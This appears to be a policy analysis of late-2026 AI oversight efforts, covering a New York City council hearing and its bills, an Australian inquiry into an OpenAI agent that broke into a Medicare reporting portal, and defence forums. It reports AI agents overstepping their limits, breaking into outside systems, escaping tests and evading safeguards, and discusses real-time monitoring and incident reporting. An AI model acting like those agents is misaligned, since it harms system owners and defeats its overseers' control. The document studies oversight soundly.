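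Menin began by asking each of them to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". According to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), an Associated Press report, Dwyer said she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". She added that developers should not train a model unless they can make an "extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control. Menin called this "flippant at best".

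The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reports the other answers. Graham said Anthropic had spent four years trying to quantify risks, including biological and cyber risks, and had published reports on how likely it thought certain threats were. He described the work as intricate. Cahill did not want to be imprecise. Friend said predicting catastrophic risk was not a perfect science, and that nobody yet had a rigorous enough basis to assign precise probabilities to some catastrophes. Menin concluded that none of the companies there could quantify the risk of "something cataclysmic", and found the answers "troubling at best".

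Friend's answer is the easiest to defend. Engineers can estimate the risk of a plane crash from millions of flights, but no AI system has yet caused a disaster of the kind Menin meant, so any figure would rest on judgement. Informed people judge the risk very differently, as Schumer found when he asked his private forum much the same question in 2023.

Dwyer's answer also has a precedent in that forum, where Malo Bourgon of MIRI thought the exact number mattered little. The argument is more awkward coming from a company that trains frontier models. If a 1% chance is too high, OpenAI must believe that its own models carry less risk than that, which is a claim about the number Dwyer said she did not know. Her "extremely strong case" also needs some standard of proof, and OpenAI plainly had no such case for the agents that escaped its tests in July.

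Cahill's reluctance to give an imprecise answer was closer to evasion, because Menin would presumably have accepted a range. A witness who won't estimate the probability of catastrophe can still give figures for the things a company does count. Anthropic had already published one such figure in July, the number of test runs in which a model had entered real organizations' systems. These counts don't yield a probability of disaster, but a council could compare them across companies and years.

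They would also have made better use of the oath, because a witness commits perjury by knowingly giving a false count but not by making a forecast that turns out to be wrong. Menin's most prominent question asked for a forecast, and a sworn answer to that is hardly more useful than one given in an interview.

Menin got further when she asked about Altman's view, published by Politico the day before, that the world should accept some bad things in return for the technology's benefits. She asked why the public should agree to that. According to the Wall Street Journal's Dugan, Dwyer replied that some risks were clearly unacceptable but that OpenAI wanted to get the technology to as many people as possible. Dwyer did not say which bad things would be acceptable, or who should decide.

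### A promise not to release

Menin then asked the four, under oath, to commit to withholding any model that failed either an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not chosen. The second condition matters more because a developer that picks its own evaluators can avoid the strict ones, and can set the terms of their work, as OpenAI did with the investigators of the July attack.

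According to ABC Color's Spanish account, Dwyer told her that OpenAI would not release models "we do not consider safe". Dwyer also said that outside evaluators and the American and British governments take part in OpenAI's testing, and that the company had delayed releases to strengthen safeguards and would do so again. Graham called independent evaluation one of the most important parts of the process. Cahill said Meta's safety system has several layers, and Friend said Google uses set frameworks to detect dangerous abilities.

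None of these answers, as ABC Color reports them, is the promise Menin asked for. Dwyer's answer leaves the final judgement with OpenAI, which could still consider a model safe after it failed an outside test. Graham endorsed outside evaluation but did not agree to be bound by it. The oath could not have made a promise legally binding, although a company that broke one might face a claim for deceiving its customers.

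Six days after OpenAI signed the voluntary White House accord, Dwyer conceded that voluntary commitments and self-regulation are not enough to make AI safe, and said the company supported specific regulation of frontier models. Her colleague Tom Duff Gordon took much the same position in London the following week, so she probably would have said this without being under oath.

Friend preferred a comprehensive federal framework, citing national security. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026) quotes her as saying "if it's illegal without AI, it's still illegal with AI". That holds for a person who uses a model to commit fraud, but it is less reassuring when an agent breaks into a computer on its own, because of the problem of proving intent that Paul Ohm had raised in the Senate the week before.

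### The former employees

Three former insiders also testified: Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic in September; Alex Turner, a former alignment researcher at Google DeepMind; and Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave evidence to the Senate and the Commons the same autumn. Turner and Kokotajlo joined by video.

Coxon was the most valuable witness on current practice because he had been inside a leading company a few weeks earlier. He called the companies "extremely reckless" and said they work by moving fast and fixing things later, which suits a photo-sharing app but not a technology this powerful. He thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs" on the current path, and that extinction could result. This puts the probability of losing control above 50%. The estimate rests on judgement, as any figure from the companies would have, but it shows that a willing witness can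 give at least a rough one.

Menin asked how the country should balance safety against the race with China. Turner answered that China was not the only potential adversary. He said the United States was "racing to build and grow our own adversary", meaning misaligned AI. Kokotajlo asked for more transparency and a slower pace.

The company witnesses did not directly address the prediction of extinction. They told the council that their products were already improving people's lives and that they were focusing on safety. By then, their chief executives had moved closer to Coxon's position. Within days of his resignation, Amodei, Altman and Musk had all said that development needed to slow down.

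The two accounts clashed most sharply over retaliation. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Dwyer testified that she had not been involved and did not know whether that was why they were fired, but that OpenAI has strong policies protecting employees who report safety concerns. Like Castillo Madrid, she was under oath but could not settle the question.

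Menin said that whistleblowers are the reason the world learned of AI's potential dangers. That overstates their role in exposing the July attack, which the victim disclosed. But only insiders could have reported the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May.

### The bills

Menin had a package of ten bills ready before the hearing. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) and *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat* (Shore News Network) describe the main ones. The table also includes Introduction 504, a separate measure by Deputy Speaker Nantasha Williams, with details from *NYC Council Introduction 504* (intro.nyc, 2026).

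| Proposal | What it would do | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Validation and shutdown (the lead bill) | Ban the marketing, sale or deployment of AI systems in the city without third-party validation and a way for a human operator to shut them down; penalty of up to $25,000 per violation | Pending, October 2026 |
| Whistleblower protection | Cover employees and some contractors who report AI conduct they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific threat to public health or safety | Pending, October 2026 |
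| Complaints and rewards | Let people report violations to the city's consumer department and receive 25% of any money it recovers | Pending, October 2026 |
| Right to sue | Let people sue a company whose weak safeguards led to foreseeable misuse that harmed them | Pending, October 2026 |
| Incident reports | Require city contractors to report AI safety incidents within 24 hours | Pending, October 2026 |
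| Workforce reports | Require city agencies to report how AI affects their staff | Pending, October 2026 |
| Introduction 504 | Let officials and candidates forbid AI systems to imitate them; fine of up to $2,500 per depiction | Postponed in the Committee of the Whole |

Dugan called the shutdown mechanism a "city-run" kill switch. Chen and Shore News Network both describe a switch that a human operator controls, which would normally mean the company running the system. By their account, the city could fine a company for not having a switch but could not operate the switch itself.

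Before the hearing, Menin said she wanted to ask the companies how a kill switch would work and whether it would be effective. OpenAI was slow to notice the July attack, which suggests that a kill switch might not be used in time because nobody would see a reason to use it. The bills on whistleblowers and incident reports may therefore matter more than the kill switch bill, which drew the headlines.

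The reward goes further than protection from retaliation. An engineer who reports a danger may lose a very well-paid job, and a law against retaliation helps only after a dispute that can last years. But a quarter of a $25,000 penalty is $6,250, which is little compensation for that risk. The reward would be a real incentive only if the city could count many violations at once.

### What a city can do about a model built elsewhere

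New York already regulates some uses of AI. Since July 2023 its consumer department has enforced rules requiring employers to tell job candidates when they use automated hiring tools (Hoodline, 2026). The council set enforceable standards for city agencies in a 2025 package (New York City Council, *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office*, 2025). In November 2026 it voted 44 to 5 to stop businesses from using personal data to charge customers different prices, according to Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*.

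Each of these laws governs what an employer, an agency or a shop does in New York. The lead bill likewise attaches its conditions to sale and deployment in the city. American courts sometimes allow this even when the conditions concern how a product was made elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, most of which are raised in other states. The city could use that ruling to defend a validation rule, though a developer would answer that offering one version of an online model in Brooklyn and another in New Jersey would be very difficult.

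The city has no comparable power over training and internal testing in California, so the lead bill would not have applied to the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The right to sue might cover some harm that an internal model does to a New Yorker, but the bill, as Shore News Network describes it, concerns misuse by people rather than agents acting on their own.

The duty on city contractors to report incidents within 24 hours probably has the strongest legal basis, because any customer can set terms in its contracts. It would also give the city information it now gets from the news. Its reach depends on which companies want the city's business, and on whether the duty covers everything a contractor's models do or only what they do for the city.

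State law also limits what the council can do. A city in New York may not pass a law that conflicts with state law, and the state already has a statute on frontier developers, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. State legislators also have a bill on outside verification of developers' safety compliance, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The more the state legislates in this field, the more easily a developer can argue that state law leaves the city no room to legislate.

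Federal law could override both city and state rules. Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) reports that governors accept that Congress can do more about AI than they can, and that Trump has warned states not to regulate it. The FRONTIER Act, if passed, could override the city's validation rule along with the state laws. Rules for the city's own agencies and contractors would be more likely to survive.

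## The Australian inquiry into an OpenAI agent's access to government files

The day after the New York hearing, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized in Sydney to a committee of the Australian Parliament. In June one of the company's agents had broken into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI had not told the government until September. Committee members could question a foreign developer about its agent's break-in at their own government's website, a much narrower subject than Menin's worst-case scenario.

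### The break-in

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled them in Parliament on 23 November at the request of Senator Fatima Payman.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. Canberra time on 19 June (still 18 June in the United States), it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare.

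According to OpenAI, the agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, or had kept a way back in.

Kwon later described the break-in as "not super sophisticated". That offers Services Australia little reassurance, because a flaw that lets a stranger run commands on a server is among the most serious a website can have. The break-in did little harm, largely because of what the portal held.

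The agent was working on an ordinary research question, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a hacking exercise. Extra precautions applied only to hacking exercises would not have covered this agent.

### Three months of delay

OpenAI found the Medicare break-in while reviewing billions of agent runs, a search it began after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email until the following afternoon.

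| Period in 2026 (Canberra dates) | What happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | The break-in went unrecorded at OpenAI and unnoticed at Services Australia | Up to 54 days |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI knew but did not tell Australia | At least 29 days |
| 10 to 11 September | OpenAI's email sat in the public inbox | Almost 36 hours |
| 11 to 15 September | Services Australia checked the report and confirmed the vulnerability | 4 days |
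| 15 to 19 September | The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity and AI safety officials | About 4 days |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the access later that month. iTnews reported in *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* that the government had disclosed the agent's access to "public and non-public files". Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, and the government later called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

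OpenAI did not dispute this. The tabled documents show that the government was slow too, as a warning about a Medicare server took nine days to get from an inbox to the prime minister's office. They also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to. But the government's delay does not excuse OpenAI's delay of a month before it. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and the government had been just as slow, Albanese's office would have known by 21 August.

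### A committee older than the scandal

Both houses of Parliament set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, before anyone in Parliament had heard of the break-in, so they did not create it to investigate OpenAI. OpenAI had by then known about the break-in for at least eight days. The opposition Coalition of the Liberal and National parties proposed the committee, and the Labor government agreed.

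In their *Joint Statement* (2026), the opposition's Hastie, Duniam and Violi wanted the inquiry to study AI's effects on national security, productivity, competitiveness and living standards. They also wanted it to examine whether existing laws were adequate and how much control Australia had over its own data. In *From patchwork to playbook* (2026), Webb, Newcomb and colleagues count 13 areas of focus, including copyright, which took up a good part of the October hearings.

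Jo Briskey, a Labor MP, chairs the committee of 12. A petitioner on the campaign site GetUp complained that Labor and the Coalition dominated it, with Kate Chaney as the only independent, and that the public had 16 working days to comment on its terms of reference. The petitioner suspected that the two big parties had already decided the findings, but offered no evidence beyond the timetable. The short deadline did mean that outside experts could not have addressed the breach in their submissions, which closed on 14 September, the day Services Australia began checking OpenAI's report.

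Australian parliamentary committees can normally summon witnesses and documents, and either house can punish people who refuse. But a summons has little practical force in California, where OpenAI is based, and the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 caps the fine for a company at A$25,000, which is less than OpenAI was spending every hour on its review of agent activity.

Sam Altman declined to appear. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, thought that Kwon's seniority showed OpenAI was serious about repairing relations, although Altman would have drawn more coverage. OpenAI had commercial reasons to send someone senior, because AI companies want to build data centres and research labs in Australia and need the government's goodwill and public acceptance to do it.

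### Kwon's evidence

OpenAI had apologized in a blog post the week before, when it announced that Kwon would attend, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). On 6 October, Kwon repeated the apology and conceded most of the points members raised.

He agreed that the break-in "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

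Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and because it had treated the matter as a technical problem and looked for technical staff to tell, according to the Kenyan broadcaster KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. When asked why the company had not gone directly to ministers, he said that in retrospect it should have.

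The first reason has some merit, since establishing whether an agent has seen patient records takes work. But OpenAI could have told Services Australia about the security flaw in its server before finishing that work. Kwon accepted this, saying the company had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

He also said that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training, and that an alarm went off if they used the internet in unintended ways, so that staff could stop the training. As evidence, he cited a recent case in which OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. By then the company had confirmed that agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state websites, and it had warned more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

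Kwon said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' testing as far back as November 2025. The review covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than US$500,000 a day. He said OpenAI devotes a "low double-digit percentage" of its total computing power to alignment.

Press accounts of the hearing do not mention Kwon refusing to answer a question or any private session. Beforehand, he read reporters a short statement and took no questions. Not every question at the hearing was about the breach. Towards the end, Andrew Hastie, one of the committee's original proponents, asked him for a 60-second pitch on the benefits of AI.

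Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, appeared at the same hearing. He said the company had searched its transcripts and found no unauthorized access to Australian government websites, and that it would have told the government "within a matter of days or sooner" if it had. That promise applies only once a company has found an incident, and Anthropic overlooked a January break-in when it first searched its records in July.

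### From the hearing to a proposed law

The committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October, six days after Kwon's appearance. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee's early advice was that the government should place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, and should immediately review how it protects its own data. The committee also said that companies that wanted to train models in Australia should have to give security agencies early access to the models.

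This last condition uses Australia's main leverage, which is its ability to refuse a company something it wants. It would do less about a model trained in the United States that reaches an Australian server over the internet.

On 10 November the government announced that it would legislate safety and security duties for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, lists the duties. Companies would have to secure their models throughout development, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation and notify the government of incidents "rapidly". A new regulator could impose significant penalties, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise. The announcement did not include a draft bill, a start date or a definition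 of the companies covered.

The government released the recommendations of its own rapid review on the same day and accepted all 18. One is for officials to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). This does not itself create a reporting duty, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out.

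Another recommendation raises the possibility of a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. This could avoid the problem of proving intent that Paul Ohm described, because a prosecutor could focus on the company's precautions. Australia would be the first country to adopt such an offence for AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, but in November the government was still deciding whether to adopt it.

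The government kept the review's findings secret, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections". The public cannot check his claim, and it seems at odds with Kwon's admission that Services Australia might never have found the break-in. Services Australia also helped run the review, although its own security and its handling of OpenAI's email were among the obvious subjects for it.

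The committee finished its work in late November with a report called "Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way". Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) summarizes the report's 46 recommendations. The committee wanted clear deadlines for reporting incidents, a permanent parliamentary committee on AI and more money for the AI Safety Institute. It also wanted independent evaluators to have "employee-like access" to developers, much as Marius Hobbhahn had proposed to the US Senate a week before the Sydney hearing. Developers that train models abroad could meet the same requirement through AI safety institutes in other countries, which partly fills the gap in the October letter.

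None of this had changed the law by early December, and the government planned to introduce its legislation in 2027. OpenAI's new notification practice and the Australian taskforce it promised were voluntary, and the press reported no binding agreement between the company and the government.

### How much the hearing changed

Australia moved quickly by its own standards. An earlier Senate committee on AI delivered its final report in November 2024, and the Australian Government (2026) did not table a response until 1 April 2026. This time ministers announced legislation 29 days after the committee's letter and described their plans as in line with its advice.

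The government had been preparing mandatory AI standards since before the committee existed. On 18 September, cmwlsn (2026) wrote in *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* that the proposed standards included reporting of "rogue AI" incidents. Albanese's office learned of the Medicare break-in at about that time, so the government probably didn't get the idea from the break-in or the hearing.

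The hearing probably made the proposal easier to pursue. Kwon said that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure because it would set "clear expectations", and that the company had been trying to devise a standard for its own voluntary actions. Ministers could then propose a reporting duty with the public support of the developer at the centre of the scandal.

### How fast a developer should have to report

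"Rapidly" could mean hours or weeks, and the government had not set a deadline by December. Kwon's 48 hours and Orr's "days" suggest that developers could accept a short one. Australia already requires operators of critical infrastructure to report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours and others within 72, but that duty falls on the organization under attack. A duty on developers would cover cases like this one, in which Services Australia did not know about the attack.

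The effect of a 48-hour reporting deadline depends on when it starts. If it had run from OpenAI's internal record of 12 August, the Australian government would have learned of the break-in about four weeks earlier. It would not have shortened the seven or eight weeks before that, when the break-in was recorded in OpenAI's logs but went unnoticed. Real-time monitoring of the kind Kwon described addresses that longer delay, so a reporting law would work much better alongside a duty to monitor.

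If the deadline were very short, developers would send more reports that turn out to be wrong, and government security teams would have to check them. Services Australia needed four days to confirm OpenAI's report, even though the report described the method. Still, only the agency can examine the evidence on its own servers, so it makes little sense to wait for the developer to work out everything that happened. The law could require a brief first notice and a fuller account later.

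A notification requirement also has to specify where the notice goes. A round-the-clock contact point would have eliminated most of the 36 hours that OpenAI's email spent in the inbox, and a rule that the recipient must inform the national cybersecurity coordinator would have shortened the days-long delay that followed.

The committee was concerned that companies might hesitate to report evidence against themselves. It recommended barring regulators from basing penalties on what a company is required to tell certain authorities about possible unauthorized activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and punish what they found. This would remove one reason for a company's lawyers to delay a notice, though a company might also disclose more than required in the hope of making a later case against it harder to build. The government's announcement did not include this protection,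 but its rapid review had recommended exploring ways to support the reporting of incidents and near misses.

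## Defence and security forums

At defence and security forums, ministers, officers, lawmakers and executives meet for a day or a weekend and talk partly in public and partly in private. They leave without agreeing on a text, unlike the Australian committee, which sent its prime minister written advice. Some of the companies that speak at these forums also sell AI to armed forces, so the officials in the audience may be their customers.

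### How a forum works

The Halifax International Security Forum takes place each November in a hotel in Nova Scotia. HFX, a non-profit based in Washington, runs the forum, and Canada's defence minister hosts it. Peter Van Praagh, the president of HFX, founded it in 2009. In Be Giant's *‘The United States has become so unpredictable now that nobody can wait’*, he calls it "an education opportunity for policymakers".

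HFX chooses its guests. From 2017 it held a panel with two local universities, typically its only public event, but it dropped this in 2025. The organizers said they had trouble finding speakers early enough, according to The Dalhousie Gazette's *Halifax International Security Forum skips annual public panel with Dalhousie, SMU* (2025). The forum's sponsors in 2026 included the Canadian government, NATO and the news outlet Politico (Halvorsen, *Security forum returns to Halifax as city, country sits at defence inflection*, 2026). A group of companies called Club HFX also supports its mission.

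The agenda that HFX (2025) published for the previous year's forum shows that outsiders can follow little of the weekend. The main sessions, where eight US senators spoke, were on the record. On Saturday evening, however, guests split up among 21 simultaneous dinners, so each guest could hear only one of the conversations. All the dinners were under the Chatham House Rule, which bars participants from revealing who said what.

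The two sessions most clearly about AI were private. A Google Cloud executive spoke late on the Friday about China's approach to AI, and David Zapolsky, Amazon's chief legal officer, spoke at a dinner called "Smart Power: The AI Fight for the Future". Zapolsky also gave an on-the-record interview that afternoon. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a speaker on the agenda.

A meeting in Ottawa in June 2026 shows how the Chatham House Rule limits what outsiders can do with what was said. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a discussion of frontier AI risk at the British High Commission. An unnamed advocate told the guests that people who build models at the leading companies were "very concerned" about the speed of development and wanted countries such as Canada to act. If true, this is important, but a parliamentary committee could not follow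 it up because it would not know whom to call as a witness.

Guests also use the forums for private meetings. At Halifax in 2025 the European Union's defence commissioner met Canada's defence minister, David McGuinty, to discuss their security partnership, according to a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS's *Halifax International Security Forum*). Governments sometimes save announcements for the forums. In 2024 McGuinty's predecessor announced joint research with Australia on missile threats in his opening speech (National Defence's *Minister Blair concludes 16th Halifax International Security Forum* (2024)). The two governments must have negotiated most of that agreement beforehand and used the forum to publicise it.

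### Halifax in November 2026

The 2026 Halifax International Security Forum ran from 20 to 22 November and drew about 300 people. *Canada Hosted Huge Defence Summit* (CANADALAND, 2026) reports that they came from 70 countries. A bipartisan delegation from the US Congress attended, but nobody came from the Pentagon or the State Department. Global Dispatches' *Live From the Halifax International Security Forum* describes their absence as a deliberate choice by the Trump administration.

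Earlier administrations of both parties had sent senior military officials, and sometimes the defence secretary, to the Halifax forum. AP's *Head of Canadian security forum warns world can no longer count on* traces the change to the Pentagon's 2025 restrictions on attending think tank events. Robertson (2025), in *This Year in Halifax*, quotes an order against attending events by "America Last organizations that promote globalism". According to Johnson's (2025) opinion article *US-Canada national security breakdown*, the Pentagon first aimed this policy at the Aspen Security Forum in Colorado, and Halifax later appeared on a list of banned events.

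AI was a central subject in 2026, but the guests mostly discussed its use in war. Before the forum, HFX published essays by two Ukrainians who disagreed about this use. Oleksandra Matviichuk, who heads the Center for Civil Liberties, feared what Russia would do with drones that no longer needed a human operator. Kateryna Chernohorenko, a former deputy defence minister, argued that AI could sort through large amounts of video and take risks in place of soldiers. Van Beek (2026) judged in *‘Defence city’ is complicity* that the conference leaned towards Chernohorenko's side and focused largely on the technology's potential. Van Praagh told Halvorsen that discussions were needed to "ensure that human beings are still making the final decisions" about such weapons.

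Autonomous drones pose a different problem from frontier AI security risk. The danger of a drone depends mainly on what its commander allows it to do, and its software can be small and cheap. Theft of a frontier model, or an agent's escape from a test, happens at the developer, often before any army has used the model. The two problems overlap when armed forces run frontier models on their own networks, as the Pentagon has begun to do. No one from the Pentagon was at the forum to explain what limits it had set.

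Press accounts of the weekend do not mention a speaker from a frontier developer or any discussion of the agents that had broken into outside systems that year. The guests could have discussed frontier developers and these agents in private. The press also did not report any government or lawmaker announcing a measure on frontier models there.

Robertson, a former Canadian diplomat who attended the 2025 Halifax forum, complained afterwards that companies, regulators and defence planners "rarely talk in the same room". This is probably the best argument for holding such a forum. The Halifax meeting brought in the allies' defence planners but not the American ones, whose department buys far more frontier AI than any department represented there could.

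### OpenAI at the Hudson Institute

On 2 November the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, held a conference on military competition in AI between the United States and China. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's strategic initiatives on national security and was previously deputy chief of staff to the US defence secretary, focused on the terms of talks with China on AI. She said officials should "be very aware of what information you are able to expect in return", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

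Her concern is reasonable. To explain how an agent escaped, a government might have to describe how American developers build their test environments, and it would have no easy way to check whether China was hiding its own escapes. OpenAI also has an interest, because much of what the United States could share would be the company's secrets.

Three days later James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat in the House, called for a "permanent, serious" dialogue with China. *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI* (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026) reports his argument that the Chinese Communist Party does not want rogue agents in its water systems any more than Americans do. He and Zier could both be right. Warnings that an agent is loose would be a sensible place to begin, because they help the country that receives them and need not reveal how the developer trained the model. There is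 no sign that Walkinshaw was replying to Zier, or that her remarks changed policy.

Pentagon officials still speak at some think tank and media events, despite the department's objection to Halifax. Emil Michael, its technology chief, was the announced guest at a Hudson Institute event about bringing AI to the battlefield. On 23 September Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI official, appeared at an event run by the news outlet Punchbowl. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports his view that slowing AI development would be "unilateral disarmament", and that up to two million people a week were using GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. American officials are choosing audiences that are less likely to include critical allies.

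### Two senators at the Reagan Foundation

The Reagan Foundation holds defence conferences in California and Washington and publishes summaries of some of its panels. At a 2026 event on the companies and research that supply American defence, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, discussed what Congress should do about AI. According to the Reagan Foundation (2026), both thought Congress had to establish a clear legal framework.

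Banks stressed export controls, which are meant to keep the United States ahead of China, and said the annual defence authorization act would deal with AI. Gallego warned the best companies would refuse to work with a government that was too heavy-handed. He wanted Congress to say where the military may and may not use AI in the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it.

Gallego's warning shows that AI developers and the military depend on each other. Developers want the contracts, and the military wants models that only a few companies can build, so lawmakers who propose rules have to consider whether those companies will stop supplying the military.

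By Hawley's hearing in September, Gallego was asking about the readability of AI systems' reasoning instead. The July attack is enough to explain the change, but he also had an expert to question at the hearing, whereas the panel had only two senators and a moderator.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers, including Anthropic. Early in 2026 it fell out with Anthropic over how the military could use the company's Claude models. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* (2026) explains that Anthropic was worried about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon answered that its guidelines already ruled out mass surveillance with AI and machines that decide on their own to kill, but Anthropic thought the guidelines had loopholes.

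Michael helped lead the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. They broke down when the department rejected the company's terms as an infringement on the military's authority, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. The Pentagon then ended the contract and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued. In May the department made new agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to run their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Anthropic was left out, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

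Any supplier could see from this what might happen if it disagreed with the Pentagon. The evidence is mixed on whether this made the others say less in public about the dangers of AI. In September Sam Altman and Elon Musk both supported Dario Amodei's call to slow down development. OpenAI and SpaceX were military suppliers, yet less than two weeks later Stanley still spoke of a "great relationship with our frontier labs". The Pentagon had punished Anthropic for trying to limit how the military used its product, so a supplier apparently takes much less risk by warning about catastrophe in general than by refusing the Pentagon.

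In principles it published in July, OpenAI said its contracts with military customers allow no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. These limits are close to the ones Anthropic wanted. But OpenAI added that the role of companies like itself was to "help inform those decisions, not make them alone". The two companies may have differed less over which uses to forbid than over who would decide whether a particular use was forbidden, though this is a guess without the wording of both contracts.

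The setting also affects what a company says. In early September Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer and its main representative in Washington, appeared beside Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at a G20 technology summit. Brown praised President Trump's support for data centres, and Lutnick said afterwards that Anthropic had "gotten religion". Within days Amodei published his essay calling for regulation and a slower pace, which Trump angrily rejected. Someone who had heard only Brown at the summit would have had a poor idea of the company's position.

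The Pentagon stayed in contact with Anthropic despite their dispute. On 15 September Michael and Lutnick spoke with Brown by video about AI safety, although a defence official said the department's stance on Anthropic had not changed. The dispute did not keep the company out of the forums either. Harman (2026) posted the speaker biographies for that year's Aspen Security Forum, which include those of Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy and a former White House official, and Christian Brose, the president of the weapons maker Anduril.

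Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, introduced the AI Guardrails Act partly in response to the dispute. The bill would ban mass surveillance of Americans with AI, lethal force without human input, and nuclear launches by AI alone. Slotkin argued that the dispute might never have happened if these limits had already been law. A statute would also mean that Congress, rather than the supplier or the Pentagon, set these limits, as Gallego had asked it to do for the kill chain.

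### The Senate bill on Pentagon suppliers

Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill on the security of the suppliers themselves on 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord. It drew attention in early October. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) gives its name as the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. The Senate sent it to the Armed Services Committee.

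The bill would apply to companies that have or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, if they also spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years or use a model from a company that did. This covers the frontier developers and the large contractors that build on their models.

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon issues the reporting rules | 180 days after the bill becomes law |
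| Companies describe their security measures, who can reach the model weights, past incidents, and cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted unprompted | With any bid for a contract, then confirmed at least every 90 days |
| Companies report an acute risk to national security, such as the theft of weights | 72 hours after discovery |
| Companies report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model | Seven days after finding that it is material |
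| The defence secretary passes on a 72-hour notice to the armed services committees | Seven days after receiving it |

The last duty would give only the two armed services committees in Congress a right to hear about the worst incidents without depending on a company's goodwill. Greg Casar failed to get that with his letters. The notices could well be classified.

The seven-day deadline runs only from when a company decides that a problem is material, so it might not have applied to the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May. It could have made more difference after the Medicare break-in. If OpenAI had judged that incident material when recording it, the Pentagon would have learned of it about three weeks before Services Australia did.

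Like New York City's proposal for its contractors, the bill covers only companies that want government business. Anthropic once held a contract large enough to qualify, but the Pentagon ended it, and the rules would have to specify whether former suppliers are still covered. By excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon may have given up its easiest way to require information from one of the leading developers.

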